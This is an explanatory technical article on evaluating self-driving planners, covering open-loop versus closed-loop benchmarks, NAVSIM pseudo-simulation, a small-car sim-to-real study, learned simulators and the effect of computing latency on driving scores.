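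Suppose a planner makes ten decisions per second and errs on one recorded frame in a thousand (ε = 0.001). In ten seconds, *T* is 100, and the open-loop test predicts 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 mistakes. Now suppose the first mistake takes the car into a situation unlike anything in the training data, and the planner gets every later step wrong. The chance that it has made a mistake by step *t* is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. Adding this up over the 100 steps gives 4.9 expected mistakes, about 49 times the open-loop prediction. If the drive lasts twenty seconds, the open-loop prediction doubles to 0.2, but the expected number of mistakes almost quadruples, to 18.8.

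The bound for the ten-second drive is higher still, at 100² × 0.001 = 10. The planner reaches it if all its mistakes fall on the first step, because an average rate of 0.001 over 100 steps then means a 10% chance of going wrong on that step and losing all 100. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, so no smaller one holds for every problem.

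This worst case assumes that the car never recovers and that every later step adds the maximum to the total. Real drivers and planners constantly correct small deviations. Codevilla and colleagues observe that random steering errors may only make a car weave slightly around its path, while a lasting bias to one side leads to a crash. For cases with recovery, Ross and colleagues prove a milder bound of *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that a single mistake can add to the total if the expert takes over afterwards. With *u* = 5, the total for the ten-second drive is at most 0.5 above the expert's. But ε here is the planner's error rate in the situations its own driving leads to, which an open-loop test does not measure.

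For steering, even *T*² may be too optimistic. The original argument treats each action as right or wrong, but a steering angle can be wrong by any amount. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with such actions the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look harmless, and that imitation avoids this growth if the expert's data cover a wide enough range of situations. These results show that a low error on recordings cannot, without further assumptions, guarantee a low error on the road, though they don't imply that any particular planner will crash.

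### NAVSIM and pseudo-simulation

Researchers still had good reasons to use recordings. The camera images are real, while a simulator's images differ from them in ways that may affect the planner. Testing on recordings is also fast, since a computer can process thousands of scenes in parallel. Developers of language models replay recorded conversations for similar reasons. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a closed-loop test in CARLA takes hours per model, and the same model's score can vary by about five points out of 100 between runs. Recent benchmarks therefore try to keep the real images and add some of the feedback that recordings lack.

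*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name that no longer compares the planner's path with the human's. The planner sees real sensor data once and commits to a path for four seconds. A simple model of a car then follows this path on a map of the scene, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. For each scene, the score is

collisions × staying on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × safety margin + 2 × comfort) / 12,

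where each part lies between 0 and 1. A planner that causes a crash with another road user gets zero for the scene, however closely it imitated the human. A planner that chooses another safe lane no longer loses points for being different.

The benchmark also leaves out easy scenes. Filtering them out lowered the score of a car that kept its speed and direction from 79% to 22%, while the human drivers' score rose from 91% to 95%. On the filtered recordings, a blind planner like Baidu's scored 65.6%, compared with 83.4% to 84.0% for four planners with sensors.

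This captures the physical consequences of one plan, but the planner never receives input from where its plan has taken the car. The benchmark's designers compared the new score with closed-loop scores in nuPlan for 151 planners. For each of the five types of planner, the new score tracked the closed-loop scores better than the older distance-based score did. They still warned that a high score does not always mean good closed-loop driving, and encouraged researchers to use simulators such as CARLA as well.

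Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second look, in a method that became NAVSIM v2:

1. The planner sees the real images and plans four seconds ahead. A simulation carries out the plan, and other vehicles now react to it.
2. Before the test, the researchers have used the recording to build a three-dimensional model of the scene and rendered views from places where a car might be after four seconds. These lie up to two metres to either side of the human's position, and at various distances along the road.
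3. The planner makes a new four-second plan from each of these views, about 12 per scene on average.
4. The views closest to where the first plan ended count most. The final score is the product of the first score and this weighted average.

Because the views exist before the test begins, a computer can process them all in parallel. The planner plans 13 times per scene, compared with 80 in an eight-second closed-loop simulation. Preparing a scene takes one to two hours of computing, but researchers can then reuse it for every planner.

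Cao and colleagues checked the method with 83 planners. Its scores accounted for 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, a modest gain over the 70% for a single look. The nuPlan simulator gave these planners exact positions instead of images, so the comparison did not test the rendered views. To test those, the researchers used one camera-based planner trained only on real images. It scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on rendered images from the same positions, so the rendering did little harm. From the shifted positions its score fell to 44.2, a drop that an ordinary open-loop test would have missed.

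Stronger planners have the same weakness to a lesser degree. DrivoR had the highest score of any camera-based planner on the method's public leaderboard in March 2026. On the collision score, 100 means that the planner caused no collisions. DrivoR scored 99.1 from the real starting positions and 92.3 from the rendered ones.

The planner sees the scene only twice in eight seconds, so the test still cannot reproduce a long chain of errors. The prepared positions also limit how far a planner can go wrong. The weights always add up to one, so if the first plan ends three metres to the side of the human's position, almost all the weight goes to a prepared view only two metres to the side. The planner then has to recover from a smaller error than the one it made. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their scores predict driving on real roads.

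### Benchmark practice in 2025 and 2026

The results from 2018 to 2023 changed how researchers compare planners, although they still use the distance score. *MomADv2* (2026), for example, reports open-loop accuracy on nuScenes beside results from NAVSIM and from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short closed-loop routes in CARLA. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls Bench2Drive the default closed-loop benchmark for planners that learn to drive directly from sensor data. Other papers use simulators built from real recordings. *PlanWAM* (2026) runs a planner trained on NAVSIM's data without changes in HUGSIM, which renders each view from wherever the planner has driven the car. According to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the original NAVSIM is best seen as an open-loop test with simulation-based scores.

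Wang and colleagues tested how well NAVSIM predicts results on Bench2Drive, using eight planners with published scores on both. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The old score, based on distance from the human's path, was a much worse predictor in a separate comparison of seven planners. UniAD stayed closest to the human's path but had the second-lowest driving score.

A correlation of 0.90 is encouraging, but it comes from only eight planners, and SafeDrive was an exception. It had the best NAVSIM results for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safety margin, yet it came only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, since Bench2Drive penalises cars that drive too slowly or run out of time. Among the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress predicted the driving score best, with a correlation of 0.83, while the correlation for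 avoiding collisions was only 0.45.

Even the higher figure is the wrong measure for a safety claim, because the driving score mixes safety with progress and the study did not compare collisions on NAVSIM with collisions on Bench2Drive. NAVSIM may therefore be good for choosing which planners to develop further without being good for estimating how often they will crash.

Other recent results also show that open-loop scores are partly correlated with closed-loop driving. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested models that process images and text on three levels of open-loop tasks and then in closed-loop driving. The rank correlation with driving was 0.66 for the most basic level, grounding in the scene, and 0.42 for higher-level reasoning. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a test on 28 kinds of events that are harder than everyday driving. The best of 20 learned planners succeeded in 62% of cases and a rule-based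 planner in 81%, and improvements in open-loop scores did not reliably carry over to closed-loop driving.

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends combining at least one open-loop test, which uses real recordings, with one closed-loop test in which other road users react. The two can disagree because open-loop scores may penalise a safe alternative to the human's path, or because closed-loop scores depend on the controller, the simulated physics and chance. *LaWanle* excludes CARLA benchmarks from its comparison on the grounds that a planner can overfit to their game-engine images and small number of scripted scenes.

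## One small car tested in four setups

The nuPlan simulator supplies exact positions, so it cannot show how a car drives when its sensors miss something. Studying that requires running the same driving software on simulated and real sensor data and comparing where it fails. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco did this with a toy-scale car on indoor tracks, in four setups that ranged from full simulation to the physical car in a real room.

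The car carried a camera and a depth sensor (a lidar that measures distances up to five metres). Two drivers controlled it in turn. The *end-to-end driver* was a neural network that converted camera images directly into driving commands. The researchers had trained it on nearly 180,000 images, including mirrored copies, from 50 real laps of one room. The *modular driver* used only the depth sensor. It grouped neighbouring depth points into obstacles, planned a path around them and steered along it.

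### How each setup produced the driver's input

| Setup | Car that moves | Camera and depth data |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Simulated | Rendered by the simulator |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Rendered by the simulator |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with rendered obstacles added |
| Real room | Real | Real |

The simulated rooms were fairly careful copies of the real ones. The researchers used high-resolution photographs of the floors as textures and matched the lane markings in each room.

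In the vehicle-in-the-loop setup, motion-capture cameras around the track measured the real car's position 100 times per second. The simulator moved a virtual car to the same position in a virtual room and rendered what its sensors would record there. The driver received only this rendered data, but its commands went to the real car, so the test included real motors, tyres and floor. The real car's next position then determined the next image.

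For mixed reality, the simulator rendered only the obstacles, as seen from the real car's position. Software then pasted them into the real camera image. For the depth data, the software compared the real and simulated values at each pixel and kept the nearer one, because a near object hides whatever is behind it.

The virtual obstacles did not appear exactly where real ones would have. On a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with the real obstacle in the image, a single virtual obstacle 40 centimetres ahead scored 0.81. Two side by side at 160 centimetres scored only 0.29, probably because the lens distorts the edges of the picture.

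### Errors in both directions

The researchers counted a run as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. In the easy layout, both obstacles stood on straight sections. In the hard layout, one stood on a bend and the other immediately after it. A third test took place in an unfamiliar room with a busier background, a different floor colour, thinner lane markings and no centre line.

| Test | Driver | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real room |
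|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy layout | End-to-end | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy layout | Modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard layout | End-to-end | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard layout | Modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room | End-to-end | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room | Modular | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

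In the hard layout, the simulation underestimated the end-to-end driver and overestimated the modular one. The end-to-end driver left the simulated track every time it tried to avoid an obstacle, but it completed every real run. Engineers who trusted the simulation would have tried to fix a driver that worked. The modular driver passed all eight simulated runs, but in the real room it hit an obstacle twice and left the track twice.

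In the unfamiliar room, the simulation erred in the opposite direction for the end-to-end driver, which completed every simulated run but failed every real one, on average after about 37% of the track. The researchers suggest that the simulator's unvarying images hid how different the new room looked, but they did not test this. Because the simulation was too hard for this driver in one room and too easy in the other, no fixed correction to the results would have worked.

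Vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed reality both use the real car, so comparing them isolates the effect of the sensor data. In the hard layout, the end-to-end driver failed all five runs on rendered images and none on real images with pasted obstacles. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven with a probability of 0.008 (Fisher's exact test). This is the strongest single comparison in the study, but the driver was trained only on real images, and one trained partly on rendered images might have performed better.

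The paths show the same pattern. The researchers measured the gap between two paths with the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest rope that could connect two people as each walks one of the paths from start to finish without turning back. For the end-to-end driver in the hard layout, the gap to the real path was 3.25 metres in full simulation and 3.55 metres with the real car and rendered images, but only 0.30 metres in mixed reality.

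### Supplying the true obstacle positions

The modular driver locates obstacles in a separate step, so the researchers could replace that step without changing the rest. They gave the planner the true obstacle positions and ran the hard layout eight more times each in simulation and in the real room.

| | Driver detects the obstacles | Planner receives their true positions |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in simulation | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
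| Failures in the real room | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Gap between simulated and real paths | 1.37 m | 0.25 m |

The real failures disappeared even though the car had the same motors and tyres and drove on the same floor, which points to perception as their cause. According to the researchers, the obstacles came into view late and the driver could not detect them reliably from the real depth data, whereas the simulated data were ideal.

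Some of the drop in the path gap, from 1.37 to 0.25 metres, may just reflect that the crashes had stopped. The gap is measured by the Fréchet distance, which compares whole paths, including their ends, so a real run that stops at a crash is far from a simulated run that finishes the lap.

The result is more surprising given how badly the simulated car's movements matched the real car's. When the researchers sent both cars identical commands, their average speeds differed by 0.43 metres per second, while the real car averaged 0.61. The distances they travelled differed by 0.87 metres, while the real car travelled 2.87. These two figures need some caution, because the study has the simulated car going farther but more slowly, which is hard to reconcile in trials of equal length. On left turns, the simulated car's turning radius was 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's, which was 1.79 metres.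 On right turns the error was only 0.16 metres, perhaps because the simulator's developers had calibrated it on right turns.

Errors like these would ruin a test in which the car carried out a fixed list of commands, but in a closed loop the driver can correct most of them. If the car turns too sharply, the next position measurement shows that it is off its path, and the controller steers back. But the driver cannot steer around an obstacle that it has not detected. The size of a difference therefore did not reliably predict its effect on the test result. An engineer who started by fixing the largest measured errors in the car's movements would have improved the simulated motor and steering, but the modular driver would still have passed in simulation a test that it failed half the time in reality.

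Some safety claims do depend on accurate vehicle dynamics, because a spinning car has much less time to correct itself than a slow car on a small track. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared a simulator with a real car in J-turns, in which a reversing car swings round to face the way it is travelling. The real car made the same rotation as the simulated one, but at a different rate. This defect was visible only when the simulated and real data were compared, and improving the camera images would not have removed it.

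### How much a few indoor runs can show

The modular driver failed four of eight real runs and none of eight simulated runs. Fisher's test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.08 for this difference, which is suggestive but above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test also assumes that the researchers fixed the number of runs in advance, but they kept running the real car until at least four runs had succeeded. The experiment with true obstacle positions does not fully solve the problem, because it uses the same eight real runs for comparison. If the car was unlucky in those runs, both comparisons exaggerate the effect. However, the modular driver also failed four of eight runs in mixed reality, so bad luck in the real room is not a very likely explanation. In the unfamiliar room, three failures against none gives a p-value of 0.10.

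The exact match between mixed reality and the real room is also partly due to luck. Even if the modular driver's true failure rate was one half in both setups, two series of eight runs would produce the same number of failures only about 20% of the time. The vehicle-in-the-loop setup produced two failures in eight runs, which is also statistically compatible with the real rate, so for this driver the study cannot establish that mixed reality is better.

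Equal counts can also have different causes. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, gives the example of a car that brakes hard in simulation because it falsely detects pedestrians in a crowd, and in reality because it falsely detects scraps of tyre on a motorway. The totals match, but the simulation has revealed nothing about the real fault. The small-car researchers did compare where the failures happened. The modular driver's collisions in mixed reality were in the same place as the real ones, and its lane departures were in slightly different places. Its mixed-reality path was still 0.84 metres from the real one, which is a lot on a track four metres across.

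Another weakness of mixed reality is that the obstacles are still simulated. The car might hit a real obstacle with a dark surface that returns few depth readings, but avoid its virtual copy, which returns a clean depth value at every pixel. Mixed reality is better suited to finding problems in the rest of the sensor data, such as noise from the floor and walls.

Even the runs in the real room did not test a complete deployed system. The researchers ran both drivers on a single workstation in every setup to keep latency equal. This made the comparison fairer, but it meant that a slow onboard computer could not cause a failure. The modular driver also received the car's position from the simulator or the motion-capture system, so the study did not test whether it could locate itself.

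The researchers acknowledge that they used only two tracks, that a small car lacks the suspension and mass of a full-size one, and that their simulator's images were not fully photorealistic, which may have widened the gap. They expect similar problems, to a different degree, with full-size vehicles and industrial simulators. Little research exists to check this against. Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies and found only one that investigated whether a small vehicle or robot can replace a full-size car in such tests. Of the 235 studies, 107 reported how well sensor data or perception results matched, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions.

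### Full-size vehicles and learned simulators

The closest full-size counterpart is *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group of researchers. They used a neural network to drive a Volkswagen Passat along a 450-metre residential street in Munich at 20 kilometres per hour. The network had the same design as the small car's end-to-end driver, but controlled only the steering. The researchers rebuilt the street in CARLA and tested the network there with both CARLA's ordinary graphics and images made by Gaussian splatting, a method that fits many soft, coloured blobs to photographs of a scene and can then render the scene from new positions.

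The real car completed all three runs. In simulation, the network failed all three runs with CARLA's graphics, after 20% to 23% of the route, but completed all three with the images built from photographs, although the simulated car and street were the same. This supports the finding that the images caused the false alarms, this time with a full-size car on a public road.

But 67% of the recorded points on the simulated paths still lay outside the corridor the researchers had drawn around the real drives, by half a metre on average. On a narrower street, this could change the test result. Because the real car never failed, the experiment could not show whether the better images would reveal a real failure, which matters more for safety than removing a false one.

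Other work also suggests that images reconstructed from recordings can replace real ones quite well near the recorded path. *RealEngine* (2025) reports that planners' scores on real and reconstructed camera and lidar data differed by about 1%, though only in an open-loop test.

Reconstructions become less reliable as the car moves away from where the camera has been. *FlowSim* (2026) notes that the simulator must then extrapolate to views it has no recorded data for. According to *Argus* (2026), the simulator AlpaSim keeps the car within four metres of the recorded path for this reason. This is awkward for safety tests because a car about to crash may well have left the path a careful human driver took. All ten of the end-to-end driver's false alarms on the small track, five in full simulation and five with the real car and rendered images, were lane departures.

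A simulator can be useful even if its results are systematically wrong, provided that they rise and fall with the real ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, took *n* real drives, simulated each of them, and simulated *k* further scenes that they had not driven with the system under test. They then estimated average real performance as

real average + β × (simulated average over the *k* further scenes − simulated average over the *n* driven scenes),

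where β depends on how closely the simulated and real results are related. Suppose the simulator always places the car half a metre too close to other vehicles. Both simulated averages are then wrong by the same half metre, and the error cancels out. What remains is information about whether the *n* real drives happened to be easier or harder than usual.

If the correlation between simulated and real results is ρ, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ²*k*/(*k* + *n*) of its original value, where *n* is the number of real tests and *k* the number of further simulated ones. Luo and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, applied this method to full-size cars with a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. The correlation exceeded 0.9 both for the closest distance to another vehicle and for the average distance from the lane's centre. At intersections, 138 real drives and 781 further simulated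 scenes estimated the closest distance as precisely as 807 real drives would have. On a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and the simulations saved practically no real tests until the researchers trained a model to predict the real results from the simulated ones.

These are strong results for learned simulators, but they concern averages in ordinary driving, and the researchers say their method may miss safety-critical problems. The method would not have helped with the modular driver's crashes in the hard layout. The simulation showed no crashes in any of the eight runs, so its crash count did not vary and could not correlate with anything.

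Urtasun, who leads the self-driving truck company Waabi, makes a larger claim for its simulator. She reports a "realism score" of 99.7% from paired real and simulated drives. The score is 100 × (1 − average relative distance between the two paths). She does not say what the distance is relative to. If it is the length of the drive, a 0.3% error over 500 metres is 1.5 metres, enough to put part of a truck into the next lane. Her examples are routine manoeuvres, such as changing lanes to let other vehicles merge. She calls the score "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator is faithful, but a high average on successful drives cannot show that the simulator reproduces rare failures.

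Waabi also uses mixed reality on full-size trucks. *The ultimate driving test for AI* (Urtasun, 2025) describes a truck on a test track whose onboard computer adds virtual vehicles and pedestrians to the real camera and lidar data within a few milliseconds. This setup keeps the truck's own computer in the test, which the small-car study did not do. It also lets engineers stage a head-on collision with a virtual drunk driver without endangering anyone. Urtasun does not report how often these tests and fully real ones produce the same failures.

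Developers cannot use the most realistic setup for every test, so they must choose which tests need it. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said the choice depends on the test's purpose. A simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. Many fast simulators supply true obstacle positions by default, as the small-car researchers did deliberately, so a test on one of them would probably have missed the modular driver's failures.

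In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) automate the choice of simulator for each scenario. They run a sample of scenarios in both a fast and a detailed simulator, then train a classifier to predict when the two will agree on whether the driving system fails. The fast simulator runs the scenarios where agreement is likely, and the detailed one runs the rest. In the same testing time, this method found on average 2.1 times as many failures confirmed in the detailed simulator as testing in that simulator alone. The researchers did not compare either simulator with a real car, so this method, too, would miss any failure that the detailed simulator cannot reproduce.

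## Driving simulators that wait for the software to decide

In the small-car study, both drivers ran on the same workstation, so a slow onboard computer could not cause a crash. Most driving simulators go further and pause the simulated world while the driving software computes.

In *synchronous* simulation, the simulator sends an image to the driving software and waits for a steering, throttle and brake command. It then moves the simulated world forward by one fixed step, often 0.05 seconds, and sends the next image. In *asynchronous* simulation, other cars keep driving while the software computes, and the car under test follows its old command until a new one arrives.

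Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Hardware Co-Optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*, note that CARLA's leaderboard has used the synchronous mode since version 1.0 and that Bench2Drive, which builds on it, does the same. Because the simulator waits for each decision, these benchmarks don't penalise planners for being slow. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SWIFT*, report that their planner of the same name takes 0.11 seconds per decision and scored 80.30 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, while UniDrive-WM takes 2.5 seconds and scored 79.31. At 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour), a real car would travel 37.5 metres during each of UniDrive-WM's decisions.

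### Metres travelled on an old image

At 15 metres per second, half a second of latency means the car travels 7.5 metres before it can act on what its cameras recorded. It then follows the new command until the next one is ready. If the planner handles one image at a time, that takes another half second, by which point the current command is based on an image from 15 metres back. This delay occurs even when every clock is right, unlike Starliner's missed engine burn, which happened because its clock was wrong.

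Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, give the effect on stopping distance:

*v*² / (2*a*) + *vL*,

where *v* is the car's speed, *a* its strongest braking and *L* the latency. With braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car at 15 metres per second needs 14.1 metres to stop, plus 7.5 metres for half a second of latency. If a pedestrian steps out 18 metres ahead, the car stops in time in a synchronous simulator but not on the road.

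*Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) introduced latency-aware scoring of driving software. An ordinary test compares a detector's output with the video frame it analysed, however long the analysis took. At every frame, the paper's test instead compares the detector's latest finished output with the objects' current positions. On street video, scoring this way lowered a detector's average precision, a measure of how well its boxes match the real objects, from 38.0 to 6.2. Tracking the objects, predicting their movement and choosing which frames to process raised it to 17.8. Unlimited simulated computing power added only 2.5 points.

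Li and colleagues acknowledge that a 2017 contest for object trackers had already reused a tracker's last answer whenever it missed the deadline. They extended the idea to any task that software performs on single frames. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) later applied it to three-dimensional detection with randomly varying latency. These tests are all open-loop, so a late detection lowers the score but cannot make the car hit anything.

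### Adding delay to a simulator that waits

The most direct way to include latency in a closed loop is to run the simulator asynchronously. Ji and colleagues decided against this because CARLA's asynchronous mode has no common clock and can lose data or crash the run. The usual alternative is to keep the simulator synchronous and delay the commands artificially. During the delay, the simulator moves the world forward while the car holds its last command, so a car that was turning left keeps turning left.

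Some researchers choose fixed delays to find out how much a planner tolerates. Ji and colleagues instead time every decision on their own hardware and make the planner skip the decisions it would have missed in that time. With steps of 0.05 seconds, a decision that takes 0.13 seconds makes the planner skip one decision, and the car keeps its previous command for two steps, or 0.10 seconds. This is shorter than the measured time because their formula rounds down. The formula also ignores any latency below 0.10 seconds.

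Running a driving model on only some simulator steps does not by itself reproduce its latency. According to *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026), the public version of LMDrive, a driving agent built on a language model, runs its model at every other step and repeats the last command in between. If the simulator waits whenever the model runs, each new command is still based on the current image.

The SWIFT researchers used fixed delays. They ran the 220 routes of Bench2Drive three times for each delay.

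| Injected delay | Driving score | Successful runs out of 660 |
|---|---|---|
| None (simulator waits) | 80.30 | 372 |
| 100 ms | 75.62 | 344 |
| 500 ms | 50.24 | 110 |
| 1,000 ms | 11.32 | 6 |

SWIFT's latency is about 110 milliseconds, so its standard score is roughly five points higher than it would be if the simulator counted the planner's computing time.

Longer delays make the planner act on older images. They also make it decide less often, because in this test it starts its next decision only when the delayed command takes effect. With a delay of 1,000 milliseconds, it acts on images that are a second old and decides once per second instead of ten times. A planner that started a decision every 100 milliseconds and delivered each one a second late would have the same latency but could correct its course ten times as often. Wang and colleagues did not test such a planner, so we cannot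 tell from their scores how much of the collapse came from old images and how much from infrequent decisions. The combination is realistic for a car that computes one decision at a time.

Weng and Yun found a sharper drop with a small neural network in CARLA. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the network completed at least 11 of 12 runs in every configuration. At 200 milliseconds it completed at most one, and between 83% and 100% of runs had a collision. Weng and Yun also lengthened the time between decisions along with the delay, except at 50 milliseconds. Twelve runs per configuration are enough to show a drop this large, but not to find the exact delay at which it begins.

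### Old images and old commands

This problem especially affects planners built on language models. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) timed a range of planners on the same type of graphics processor. Conventional planners needed 63 to 85 milliseconds per decision, while those built on language models or on models that predict future video needed 0.49 to 4.1 seconds.

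Two language-model planners then had a deadline of 500 milliseconds in CARLA, and the car held its last command whenever a plan was late. SimLingo, which needs about 600 milliseconds, collided on 80% to 90% of its routes. ORION, which needs about 1,020 milliseconds, missed every deadline, so its car never moved from its starting point.

In another test, the researchers froze the camera image for random periods of up to one or three seconds, while the planner still received the car's current speed and position. Collision rates stayed close to normal. This suggests that an old command does more harm than an old image, although the freezes came in bursts and a constant delay might be worse.

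The difference is plausible because a command is only a steering angle and a throttle or brake setting, so it cannot correct for any drift since the planner computed it. A planner can instead output a path for the next few seconds, which a simple controller follows by checking the car's current position many times per second. The path may not reflect the latest traffic, but the car stays on it. A latency test should therefore handle late outputs the way the deployed car does. Holding raw commands in the test would be too harsh on a car that follows paths, and following paths would be too lenient on a car that holds raw commands.

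### Why a car that gets less far can look safer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) directly compared synchronous and asynchronous simulation in *DriveWLA*. Their planner, also called DriveWLA, combines a language model with a video-prediction model. They tested it on 436 closed-loop scenarios in HUGSIM. The planner refines a random path over several steps, and the results below use five. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

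| | Simulator waits | Simulator keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 38.39 | 26.31 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 67.47 | 72.72 |
| Time to collision (safety margin) | 58.47 | 61.34 |
| Comfort | 48.95 | 18.81 |
| Route completed | 57.25 | 41.29 |

With ten steps, the overall score fell from 41.47 to 29.40, and both safety scores rose again.

The DriveWLA paper reports the rise without explaining it. The most likely reason is that the car covered much less of each route. HUGSIM checks for danger at every step of a run and averages the results. Suppose a route has an easy first half and a difficult junction in the second. One car drives the whole route in 100 steps and is in danger of a collision during 20 of them, so it scores 80 for avoiding collisions. Another car gets stuck halfway and scores 100, but only because it never reached the junction. ORION is the extreme case because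 its car never leaves the start, so it cannot run into anything.

HUGSIM's overall score guards against this by multiplying the average safety and comfort result by the share of the route completed. If comfort is perfect, the first car in the example gets 80 and the second gets 50. Anyone who reads only the collision score would choose the wrong car. The measured scores follow this pattern. When the simulator stopped waiting, DriveWLA's average safety and comfort result fell by only 8%, while the share of the route it completed fell by 28%.

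The asynchronous test may also have been too hard on DriveWLA. With five steps, the planner itself needs 0.81 seconds, but preparing and rendering the simulated images raised the average time per decision to 1.61 seconds. A real car has to process its camera images but does not have to render them, so some of the lost points may be due to the simulator's speed. Testers can avoid this by injecting a measured delay that leaves out the rendering time.

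### One slow decision at the wrong moment

A planner's average latency can hide the delays that cause crashes. Suppose 99 of 100 decisions take 90 milliseconds and the last takes 1.09 seconds. The average is 100 milliseconds, in which a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 1.5 metres. During the slow decision, the car travels 16 metres while still following its previous command. This may be harmless on an empty straight road but could be fatal at a junction.

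Ji and colleagues found that slow decisions can come at such moments. They tested UniAD, a planner that also detects objects and predicts their movement, with its real, uneven latency. It averaged 2.31 decisions per second and had a driving score of 30.69. With constant latency, it scored higher at one decision per second (32.85), two (33.50) and three (35.59). These differences alone would be weak evidence, because scores at neighbouring constant rates also vary by a point or two in no clear order.

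The timing records are more convincing. One component of UniAD predicts which parts of the road will be occupied, and another adjusts the planned path if the first detects a possible collision. Each adjustment takes more than 150 milliseconds, so the planner slows down when an obstacle appears ahead, just when the car most needs to react quickly. Removing the component that predicts occupied space raised the driving score by 17%. In a synchronous simulator, that component's computing time doesn't delay the car's response, so engineers would see only its benefits.

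A change can look like an improvement or a setback depending on how the same timings are summarized. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) describes software that decides when a driving system should run its slower models. With a system called AutoMoT, the software cut median latency from 171.3 to 107.2 milliseconds but raised the mean from 138.9 to 155.2. The typical decision became faster, but periodic calls to a large model remained slow.

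Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, argue that the worst delays, rather than the average, often determine whether a racing car stays stable. They want researchers to publish the full distribution of latencies, or at least the 95th and 99th percentiles. They offer no measurements, but UniAD's results support their argument for ordinary driving too. To reproduce these delays where they would occur, a test has to time each decision as it happens. Drawing delays at random from the right distribution would give the correct number of slow decisions but scatter them over the route, away from the obstacles that cause them.

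### Latency on a real vehicle

Knowing the model of the deployed processor is not enough to match the latency of the deployed hardware. Huang and colleagues installed several planners in a full-size electric van whose graphics processor was the same model as the one in their laboratory. The table gives the median computing time per decision in milliseconds.

| Planner | Laboratory | Van, display tools closed | Van, standard start-up |
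|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVA | 947 | 976 | 1,133 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 485 | 598 | 980 |
| ReCogDrive | 513 | 741 | 1,334 |
| WAM-Flow | 781 | 1,207 | 2,657 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 959 | 2,014 | 4,531 |

Under the standard start-up, three display tools and the compression of camera images used most of the processor time. A test that left out these harmless-looking programs would have underestimated the latency of every planner in the table.

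Computing time is also only part of the latency. In closed-loop runs, DriveVA took 1.03 seconds to compute a plan, but the plan was ready 1.50 seconds after the camera read the image. Converting images and passing them between programs took most of the remaining 0.47 seconds. The researchers had set a deadline of 1.2 seconds, which DriveVA would have met if only computing time counted.

Five planners then drove a 143-metre route at up to 4 metres per second, with a safety driver at the controls. The three that met the deadline completed 14 of 15 trips, while the two that missed it, DriveVA and ReCogDrive, completed none of ten. ReCogDrive had missed the deadline by only 4 milliseconds, which cannot explain its five failures, so the results support the deadline less strongly than they appear to.

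Another planner, LTF, completed all three trips even when the researchers held back its plans for an extra second. It failed only when the extra delay was two seconds, on both trips run with that delay. LTF tolerated far more delay than Weng and Yun's network, which failed at 200 milliseconds. The difference could be due to the van's low speed or to its controller, which followed a path instead of holding a command, but the experiments do not separate these explanations.

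### When the simulator can wait

A synchronous test is enough if the slowest decision on the vehicle's own computer, including the time to read and transfer the images, fits into one simulation step, because the simulator then leaves out almost no delay. A synchronous test can also be enough at low speed. A car that parks at 1 metre per second with a latency of 0.1 seconds moves only 10 centimetres before it responds to an image, and a tester can add that distance to the safety margin.

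Synchronous tests also suit questions that do not depend on timing, such as whether a planner recognises that it has to give way. They are easier to repeat because a busy test computer cannot change the result. A crash in a synchronous test is a serious warning because the planner failed even with unlimited time to compute. A run without a crash is much weaker evidence of safety unless the tester knows the planner's latency.

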